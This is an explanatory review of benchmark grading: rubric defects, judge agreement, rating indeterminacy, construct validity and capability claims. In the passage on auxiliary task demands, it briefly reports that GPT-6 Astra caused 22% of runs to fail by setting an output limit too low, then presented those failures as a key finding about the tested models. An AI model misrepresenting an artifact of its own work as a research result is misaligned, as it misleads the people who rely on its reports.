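| Wording of the criterion | Listed things in the reply | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award for at least one of three | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Award for all of three | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty for at least one of three | 1 | −6 | −2 |

For criteria that award points, splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one" bundles and raise them on "all" bundles. These opposite predictions help rule out the explanation that the judge merely became stricter between the two gradings, which would have lowered scores on both kinds of bundle.

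The main test used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria bundle several requirements together. In conversations with a bundle, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering model and the judge. Splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. The researchers' program could split 219 of the "at least one" bundles. In 52 of those, the reply met exactly one requirement, so it earned full credit before the split and only a fraction afterward.

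The effect was smaller over the whole benchmark because only some conversations contain a bundle. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one judge and by 0.6 to 2.2 points under another. The models' order did not change under either judge.

Splitting the bundles had the opposite effect on MentalHealthBench. Under one judge, all four models tested gained between 0.5 and 1.4 points. Under the other, three gained up to 1.8 points and the fourth's score barely changed. Penalties make up 53% of the "at least one" bundles on this benchmark, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Before a penalty bundle was split, a reply that made one of the listed mistakes lost all the points; afterwards it lost only a share of them.

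Scores on a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, moved by less than a point, but the evidence is weaker. Its bundles have no standard wording, so a program had to find them. When two models checked a sample of the program's splits, one approved 27% and the other 73%.

Choosing the right version of a criterion requires medical judgment. If any one of three drugs would treat the condition, a reply that names one deserves full credit, and the split rubric gives it too little. If the patient needs all three pieces of safety advice, the original "at least one" wording gives too much credit to a reply that includes only one or two. Dixit and Hosseini leave that choice to clinicians.

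### Planting defects in expert rubrics

When researchers deliberately damage a sound rubric, they know which version is worse. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work tasks from the benchmark GDPval and half for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They made 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight kinds of defect, such as deleted, duplicated, merged or needlessly rigid criteria.

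They then calculated 17 measures of quality from the text of each rubric, without grading any answers. One is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task, and if n of them say yes, the ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2).

With five experts, five votes give a ratio of 1, four give 0.6 and two give −0.2.

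A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the planted defect correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight kinds. Claude Opus 4.8, which read each rubric and had to name its defect or say it had none, was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of undamaged rubrics as sound.

The classifier had an advantage over Claude because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw only one version. The makers of a benchmark rarely have a clean version to compare with, so their success rate could be well below 75%. Real defects may also be subtler than planted ones. Some of the measures can also mislead. For example, merging criteria raised one measure of relevance, so it could make a rubric look better.

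Aich and colleagues also compared the weights in the original expert rubrics with the judgments of the panel, which consisted of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could assess, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. If an essential criterion is worth 2 points and two minor ones are worth 4 each, a reply that fails only the essential criterion still scores 80%. Someone would have to look at each task to decide whether the human experts or the simulated panel ranked the criteria better.

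### Rubrics written by people and by models

Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so developers often have the judge write its own. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reduces accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, then had judges choose without a rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with a rubric written by people who had not seen the answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human choice.

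| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from the human rubric over the judge's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

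The human rubric added about 27 points for most of the judges. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per task.

When models wrote rubrics, they often missed requirements that the user had not stated. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases". The human rubric gave credit for acknowledging that this is impossible and for handling a clearly defined part of the task. A model's rubric gave credit for particular software libraries and for completeness, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything.

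Judges do better on ordinary answers than this experiment suggests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This helps explain why two judges without a rubric did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Someone could also dispute the human preferences used as the standard. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking about the rate and none for assuming one. A user who wanted a rough figure might prefer an answer that assumed 3% and calculated the result. The 27-point gap therefore measures how much a human rubric helps a judge reproduce human choices, not whether human rubrics are correct.

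Even with the human rubrics, judges disagreed with the human choice on at least about 15% of pairs. Some of these disagreements were errors in applying the rubric. In one case, a judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but still preferred it for its better explanation.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

The choice of judge may matter less if the rubric matters this much. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every set of answers three times, using the official answers and marking criteria where the examiners published them.

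Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in grades, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's own score from 79% to 93% of full marks, but changed the average grade a judge gave by at most 0.6 points. Stronger and more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same grades. Lin did not test very weak models, so the result may not extend to them.

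Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, grades rose by about 7 points, and reasoning effort began to matter. A judge without the official answer has to solve the question before grading it. Judges could solve a mathematics question, and they still separated good answers to it from bad ones.

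In this experiment the criteria added almost nothing to the official answer, whereas in *RubricBench* they added a great deal. The two results are compatible because many examination questions have an official answer that already contains most of the grading standard, while a request such as the SQL conversion has none, so the criteria have to supply the standard.

Agreement of this kind shows that grading is reliable: the same answer gets about the same grade no matter who marks it or how many times it is marked. Grading is valid if the grade reflects the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Validity requires some reliability, because a grade that varies at random cannot consistently be right. But reliable grading can be consistently wrong. If six judges all apply the wrong key to the MMLU item about security properties, they agree perfectly, but their sensitivity on that item is zero.

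Lin tried to guard against this by including a blank answer sheet and a sheet with the official answers. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average, which shows that they could use both ends of the scale. This check cannot reveal a mistake in the official answers, because the judges would be comparing the wrong answer with itself. No human examiner marked the models' answers. The essays received almost identical grades with and without a rubric, and Lin points out that the essays may have been equally good or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

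The medical benchmarks also suggest that judges can apply a rubric consistently without knowing whether it is sound. Dixit and Hosseini measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Judges' agreement on whether a reply met a criterion was 0.74 to 0.88, but their average agreement on which criteria were defective was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the kind of defect.

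### Rubric scores and a checkable result

A rubric's validity is easier to test when the task also has a result that software can check. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents raw data on where genes are active in tissue and asked for a scientific conclusion. One task was to find which gene programs characterise the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its metastases. The agent chose from a fixed vocabulary, so software could compare its conclusion with one the researchers had reproduced from the data.

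Separate rubrics gave credit for important intermediate steps, such as choosing the right comparison. Four judges used them to score 792 runs. Their scores were highly reliable, with an average correlation of 0.93 between pairs of judges. The correlation between the rubric score and passing the final check was only 0.24.

Only 47 of the 792 runs (5.9%) passed, which partly explains the low correlation. With so few passes and scores that follow a bell curve, the correlation could not exceed about 0.5 even if every passing run outscored every failing one. Another reported statistic is easier to interpret, namely that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run about 79% of the time.

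Runs with high rubric scores were therefore more likely to pass, but most still failed. In the top tenth of runs by rubric score, 34.2% passed, nearly six times the overall rate. The program rejected the conclusions of the other runs in that group, about two thirds of them.

The rubrics can still serve their intended purpose of measuring partial progress, since an agent can do most of an analysis properly and make its mistake at the end. The final check is also imperfect. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject a valid conclusion they did not anticipate, because the same data may support more than one conclusion. They use the rubric scores to find where runs went wrong and base the benchmark score only on the final check.

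### When more than one grade is reasonable

For properties such as toxicity or helpfulness, there is often no definitive way to check a grade, and competent people disagree about it. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, but sometimes the standard does not determine which grade is right. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons for the second case. A task is ambiguous if it lacks context, for example about what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

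*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines rating indeterminacy as cases in which a single rater may consider several ratings correct. Most studies force the rater to choose one, but they could instead ask for a response set, which is every rating the rater considers reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one rating loses information that more data cannot recover. Suppose 100 people must each give a comment one of two ratings, and those who find both reasonable pick each half the time.

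| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced to choose: "toxic" | Forced to choose: "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Group B | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The forced choices are the same in both groups, but 40 people in Group A would reject the verdict "toxic", while nobody in Group B would. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices determine the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable. Requiring raters to choose "maybe" in such cases would be enough.

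The way people give their ratings can also determine which judge looks best. Suppose there are 100 comments, and people think either "toxic" or "not toxic" is a reasonable rating for 40 of them. When forced to choose, people call these 40 "not toxic". Judge X thinks "not toxic" is the only reasonable rating for them. Judge Y recognises that both ratings are reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Both judges agree with people on the other 60.

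| | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Judge Y | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A moderator who wants to remove everything that could reasonably be considered toxic needs Judge Y, but a standard validation study would lead them to choose Judge X.

Similarly, in an experiment with real comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when judges were measured against forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked second from last. When they were measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

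These figures depend on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the raters' response sets. They varied how often a person who chose one rating would also have accepted the other, within the range they had measured for the models. The experiments show that the ranking of judges can change substantially under plausible assumptions, but they don't show which ratings these raters would have accepted. Researchers can reduce this dependence on assumptions by collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small part of the data. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items gave results almost as good as complete response sets.

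### Comparing judges with people on contested items

Disagreement also makes it hard to say whether a judge grades as well as a person. Researchers commonly take the median of several people's ratings and measure how well the judge agrees with it. On items that people dispute, judges can then appear to grade better than people do.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, proposed Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation to check such claims. The method groups items by how much people agree about them and, within each group, compares the judge with a person whose ratings are left out of the median. They applied it to three sets of ratings from software engineering and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

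In one set, six people rated how well 400 short notes explained the reason for a change to a program. On the half of the notes that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. But a median is steadier than one person's rating, which makes it easier to agree with. When each person's ratings were compared with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57. The remaining difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

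A fairer target does not remove every bias. In another set, three people rated how completely summaries described pieces of code. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. He et al. then put one of the three people in the judge's place and used the other two people's disagreement to decide which summaries were disputed. That person led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. The lead arises because selecting summaries on which certain raters disagree guarantees low agreement between those raters, so any rater whose scores were not used in the selection looks better by comparison.

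Across all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with people less than a comparable person did, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the three sets. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not consistently do better.

For studies that need a single number, He and colleagues suggest Human-Ceiling Agreement. A judge scores 0 if it assigns ratings at random in the proportions people use, and 1 if its ratings are as close to individual people's ratings as those are to one another. Each item's weight is the average distance between random and human ratings minus the average distance between different people's ratings, or zero if that difference is negative.

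| Three people's ratings | Average distance between people | Average distance of random ratings from people's | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

If a judge gives 4 to both items that count, its average distances from people's ratings are 1 and 0.33. Its weighted improvement over random rating is 2 × (2 − 1) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.33) = 2.67. The corresponding figure for people is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so the judge's score is 2.67/4.44 = 0.60.

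The judge's rating of the third item makes no difference. This is sensible for a measure of how closely a judge follows human consensus, but we can learn little from a high score about how the judge handles disputed items.

### Ambiguity that more labels cannot remove

Collecting more ratings from a judge does not help when the judge's instructions are ambiguous. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a limit for this situation. The name refers to "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory of how much data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. PAC theory usually assumes that the labels come from one definite target. In NL-PAC, a language model produces the labels by interpreting an instruction that may have several readings.

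Suppose a model is instructed to label comments as toxic or safe, and the instruction does not mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. The model receives the same instruction whichever rule the instruction's author had in mind, so its labels follow the same distribution in both cases. Anahtarci calls such labels target-blind. In statistical terms, the two readings are observationally equivalent.

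Suppose the two readings disagree on 20 of every 100 comments. Someone who has only the model's labels must still judge those 20 comments, and each judgment will be wrong under one of the readings. The errors under the two readings therefore total at least 20, so at least one reading has 10 or more. In general, if a share D of the inputs has more than one admissible label, the worst-case error is at least D/2, however many of the model's labels are collected. More labels would only show more precisely how the model interprets the instruction, whereas the author could settle which reading was meant with one ruling on sarcastic comments.

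D is hard to measure in practice. Anahtarci counts a label as admissible if the model gives it at least a chosen probability, so D depends on the model and the prompt. In a test with the small model Qwen 2.5-3B, one wording of a task gave a limit above zero, and a paraphrase gave zero. The measurement can therefore miss an ambiguity that people would notice if the model is confident, or indicate one where people see none if the model is uncertain. The calculation also allows the reading to change from one input to the next, which no sensible interpretation may do. When Anahtarci checked two candidate readings on new inputs, they did not meet the condition for applying the limit.

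### A range of true accuracies

On ambiguous questions, the choice of reading can change how models rank as well as their true accuracy. Suppose experts sort two models' answers to 100 such questions by whether they are correct on reading 1, reading 2, both or neither.

| | Both readings | Only reading 1 | Only reading 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Model Y | 72 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

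Each way of settling the ambiguity gives a different accuracy.

| Rule for a correct answer | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on reading 1 | 78% | 73% | X |
| Correct on reading 2 | 74% | 78% | Y |
| Correct on either reading | 82% | 79% | X |
| Correct on both readings | 70% | 72% | Y |

Across the grading rules, Model X's true accuracy ranges from 70% to 82% and Model Y's from 72% to 79%, and which model is more accurate depends on the rule. Unlike an identified set, each range has no single true value that better evidence could reveal, unless the benchmark's makers intended a particular rule.

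The grader's error rates depend on the rule too. A grader that follows reading 1 perfectly has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 on that reading. On reading 2, 74 of Model X's answers are correct and the grader accepts 70 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It also accepts 8 of the 26 incorrect answers, so its specificity is 0.69. An evaluator who corrects the score using error rates measured against the grades of experts who used reading 1 will get 78%, and one whose experts used reading 2 will get 74%. The evaluators can avoid appearing to contradict each other by stating which reading their experts used or by publishing a score for each reading.

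## From correct grades to a claim about capability

Suppose the benchmark's makers have stated the intended reading of every question, every answer key is right and the grader makes no mistakes. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 1, and a model with an observed score of 0.60 answered 60% of the items correctly. Concluding that the model cannot reliably do arithmetic with prices still goes beyond that result.

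Someone who bases that claim on a set of word problems assumes that the problems are a fair sample of arithmetic with prices and that nothing else, such as confusing wording or a limit on answer length, caused the failures. Someone who claims the opposite, that the model can do the arithmetic, assumes that it calculated its correct answers instead of remembering them. Psychologists study such assumptions as questions of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of a construct. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability.

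### Three accounts of construct validity

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts of construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the oldest in 1955. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to tasks and to other constructs. For example, a theory might hold that people who reason well also have good working memory, and that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Scores on a valid reasoning test should then correlate with working memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores.

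Samuel Messick proposed the second account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. They asked whether evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can justify one conclusion but not another. Denny Borsboom's causal account, from 2004, requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

The accounts give different verdicts on a faulty rubric. The next table applies them to three graders.

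| Grader | Network of relations | Supported interpretation | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects one correct answer in five from every model | Correlations stay the same | Scores support a ranking but not a claim about how much a model can do | Ability still causes the differences in scores |
| Accepts 60% of answers whatever they contain | Correlations with related tests disappear | Scores support neither | Ability has no effect on scores |
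| Rejects answers written as "$7.00" | Correlations usually weaken | A ranking needs evidence that models use similar formats | Writing habits cause some of the differences |

For the first row, suppose three models have true accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, and the grader accepts no incorrect answers. The models score 40%, 56% and 72%. Each score is four fifths of the true accuracy, so apart from sampling error, the scores correlate with any other measure exactly as the true accuracies do. A benchmark could therefore pass every correlation test in Cronbach and Meehl's account while understating what every model can do.

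An evaluator who does not know which row describes the rubric would do different things under each account. Under the first, they would compare the scores with scores from related tests, which would expose the second grader and perhaps the third. On Messick and Kane's account, the soundness of the rubric is one of the assumptions behind an interpretation, so the evaluator needs separate evidence for it, such as expert-marked answers. Under Borsboom's account, the evaluator has to show that ability causes the verdicts. They could start by giving the grader right and wrong answers in the same format and checking that it grades them differently.

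### The case for a network, and two replies

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He objects to Borsboom's account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving as people do when they reason. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but not for reasoning in general. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to refuse to speak of a model's capabilities until someone finds such a mechanism, because people use the language of capabilities to describe and predict what models do. He also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend an interpretation but say little about what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically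 need a network to support them.

Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted average for reasoning, and check whether the correlations across models match the theory. If they do not match, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, which is Duhem's problem again. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because the methods for validating them are immature. But this could sometimes mislead researchers. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which may reflect a defect in the tests or a real difference between models and people.

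Borsboom's best reply is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two benchmarks will correlate across models if the same judge marks both and favours long answers, even if the benchmarks test no ability in common. Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. The example of the shared judge shows that a good fit is not sufficient.

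A follower of Messick and Kane could reply that many decisions do not need a theory of reasoning. A company choosing a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that the score predicts whether the model will complete them correctly. Freiesleben would also require that evidence, which he calls criterion validity, and he expects the network account to borrow more from Messick and Kane when it addresses the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Other writers treat the three accounts as complementary. That view seems better for benchmarks, because a rubric that passes the correlation tests can still fail to support a claim about how much a model can do.

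### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An anxious student can fail an exam despite having the competence to pass it, and a student who lacks that competence can still perform well by cheating.

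Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models mostly in one direction, readily discounting a model's successes but treating its failures as proof that it lacks the ability. The overlooked causes of failure fall into three groups.

An *auxiliary task demand* is something a test requires that is not part of the ability being tested. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

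A *computational bottleneck* limits how much processing a model can do before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as the researchers choose. In one question, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The same model, given the same question, favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

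*Mechanistic interference* happens when one process inside a model disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept lowering its test score until further training removed them.

Any failure could be excused in this way, so someone who blames an auxiliary factor should say what would happen without it. One example is a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. Webb and colleagues found that models could match average human performance on these analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in the models' accuracy as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models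 did badly unless they could run code. If counting explains the drop, models with a code tool should recover most of the lost accuracy. The two sides could still disagree about whether counting is part of the ability, since people also have to keep track of positions to solve these analogies.

Correct answers can also mislead. A program could get full marks on two-digit addition by looking up each answer in a table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The table would have 10,000 entries, but the program could not add 100 and 250. Millière and Rathkopf deny that such a program is competent at addition, because it cannot deal with new cases. They also reject what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the opposite mistake of denying a model's competence merely because its method differs from the human one. An unfamiliar procedure that adds any two numbers correctly is still a way of adding.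 An evaluator cannot tell such a procedure from a lookup table by a perfect score on the original test, and needs items outside the range that the model could have memorised.

### Measuring what a test adds

Developmental psychologists have long known that small children can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as not understanding the experimenter's question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. They tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way. The less demanding tests use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible continuation of a text, which researchers can read directly.

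| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap narrow in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the next digits in a pattern | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and a tempting wrong one | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read the probability of the next word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
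| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In one reflective problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50. Larger models tended strongly toward the tempting answers, so greater size did not improve results on these problems.

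In the other three rows, models generally did better on the less demanding test, and the difference was largest for small models. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. On analogies and word prediction, the ability showed up earlier with the less demanding test.

Guessing may account for part of the gap in analogical reasoning, because a model that can't do the task will still pick some right answers from a list but will almost never write the right digits by luck. Guessing cannot explain the gap in grammar, where both tests offer two sentences, or in word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities instead of counting correct answers. Those two rows are therefore the better evidence. However, the grammar result is only just significant, and two of the five model families did no better than chance when prompted about the sentences.

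These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the trend in the results suggests that a plainly worded question is now a much smaller obstacle. Researchers have since moved to tasks with several steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) concerns models that handle images as well as text. It sets out a way to separate a target task X from its prerequisites, the smaller tasks that X depends on, by having the evaluator control them:

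Cap(X; a) = P(the model succeeds at X | the evaluator puts the prerequisites in state a).

This probability is the model's natural capability if the evaluator supplies nothing, its intrinsic capability if the evaluator supplies correct results for the prerequisites, and its resilience capability if the evaluator supplies false ones.

Suppose a model has to read prices from a photograph of a menu and add them up, and it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 95% of the time once someone types in the right prices, most of its failures came from reading the photograph. If it still succeeds only half the time, the failures came from the addition or from something else the evaluator has not supplied. The resilience figure is harder to interpret, because a model that correctly adds the false prices it was given still gets the wrong total for the menu. A low figure may therefore mean that the model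 added correctly but relied on the false prices.

Current models can themselves mistake a test demand for a lack of ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI had several models attempt its staff's work in October 2026. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

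### Defining capability as a score

An evaluator might try to avoid inferring a hidden attribute by defining capability as a benchmark score. If "capable at arithmetic" means "scores at least 80% on this benchmark under this rubric", the score alone determines whether a model is capable.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour tied to a particular metric. A model has the capability if its average result, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The last condition protects against results that depend on one lucky prompt, but not against errors in the metric. If the grading program rejects "$7.00", it will reject it for every rewording of the popsicle question, and each time the model will lack the capability under this definition.

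Defining capability by the score also means that correcting an answer key changes what a model can do. The revision of GSM8K would then have turned DeepSeek-R1 from one of the weakest models at school arithmetic into one of the strongest, even though the model had not changed. No one could justify the revision by saying that the old rubric measured the model's ability wrongly, because the old rubric defined that ability.

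The definition also gives no grounds for predicting performance on other tasks. If a score means only "80% on these items under this rubric", a shop owner cannot infer from it whether the model will total a customer's bill correctly. That prediction needs evidence beyond the definition. The definition does suit cases where the test is itself the goal. For example, a company that will merge a program only when it passes a fixed set of software tests needs to know whether it passes them.

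A defender could replace the actual rubric with an ideal one that marks every answer correctly. This avoids the odd result about DeepSeek-R1, but the published score alone then can't settle whether a model meets the definition, because the evaluator also has to know how far the actual rubric departs from the ideal. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) moves further from single scores by treating capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items. It counts one failed item only as an observation, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer may have caused the failure. Grouping similar items helps with such accidents, but not with a grading fault that affects the whole group.

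*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses a maze example to distinguish evaluating performance from evaluating capability. Suppose a program reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide and never solves larger ones. It scores 80% on a test where 80 of 100 mazes are that small, and 30% on a test where only 30 are. Its capability, solving mazes up to 20 squares wide, is the same on both tests and predicts its score on a third. To identify that capability, the evaluator needs to know what makes a maze hard. Grading faults can also look like a capability limit. If the grader rejects every route longer than 50 moves, the program will seem to fail more often on large mazes, even if it solves them.

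Burden relates this view to Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin's conditional analysis of model capabilities. In Burden's summary, a model has the capability to do something if it succeeds when its output is best described as directed at doing it. Unlike the definition by score, this account depends on success rather than a grader's acceptance, so correcting the answer key changes the evidence about a model's capability but not the capability itself. The account also excludes failures in which the model was doing something else. For example, a model that responds to the popsicle question by explaining how to approach such problems, without giving a total, has not tried and failed to find the total.

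The evaluator then has to judge what task an output was an attempt at, and someone who wants to defend a model could describe every failure as an attempt at something else. Independent evidence helps, such as written working that shows the prices being added incorrectly.

A model that runs out of space halfway through a calculation is harder to classify. It tried and failed, so the failure counts against it under Burden's short wording, but not under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, because competence concerns ideal conditions. Those conditions still need limits. With unlimited attempts, a model that guesses at random will eventually answer any four-option question correctly, so a claim about competence has to specify how much time, how many attempts and which tools are allowed.

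### Agreement and disagreement between tests

A second test with a different kind of grading can show whether a low score was due to a fault in the first rubric. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak model always scores low, and a strong one scores low only if the rubric is faulty, which has a 10% chance. After one low score, the probability that the model is weak is 1/1.1, or about 91%. After a second low score from a test whose rubric has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, it is 1/1.01, or about 99%. If both tests use the same answer key or the same judge, the probability stays near 91% after the second low score.

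When two tests disagree, at least one of them is not measuring what the evaluator thought. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch also grades models on tasks from its own work, using the standards it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for six models, including the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard, so a top place on the index did not mean a model was ready for this work.

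Faulty grading is one possible reason, but there are others. The model that ranks first on an index has only done better than the others, and it can still fall short of a fixed standard. A single index can also hide differences between models' strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. The model that is lower on the index could therefore do better on tasks that draw more on software engineering than on mathematics.

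Chance can also hide or create a difference between two models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, with one attempt per model at each. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, at 169 to 166, while the two roughly tied on the work tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, 11 tasks give a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. The tie is therefore compatible with a real lead for either model.

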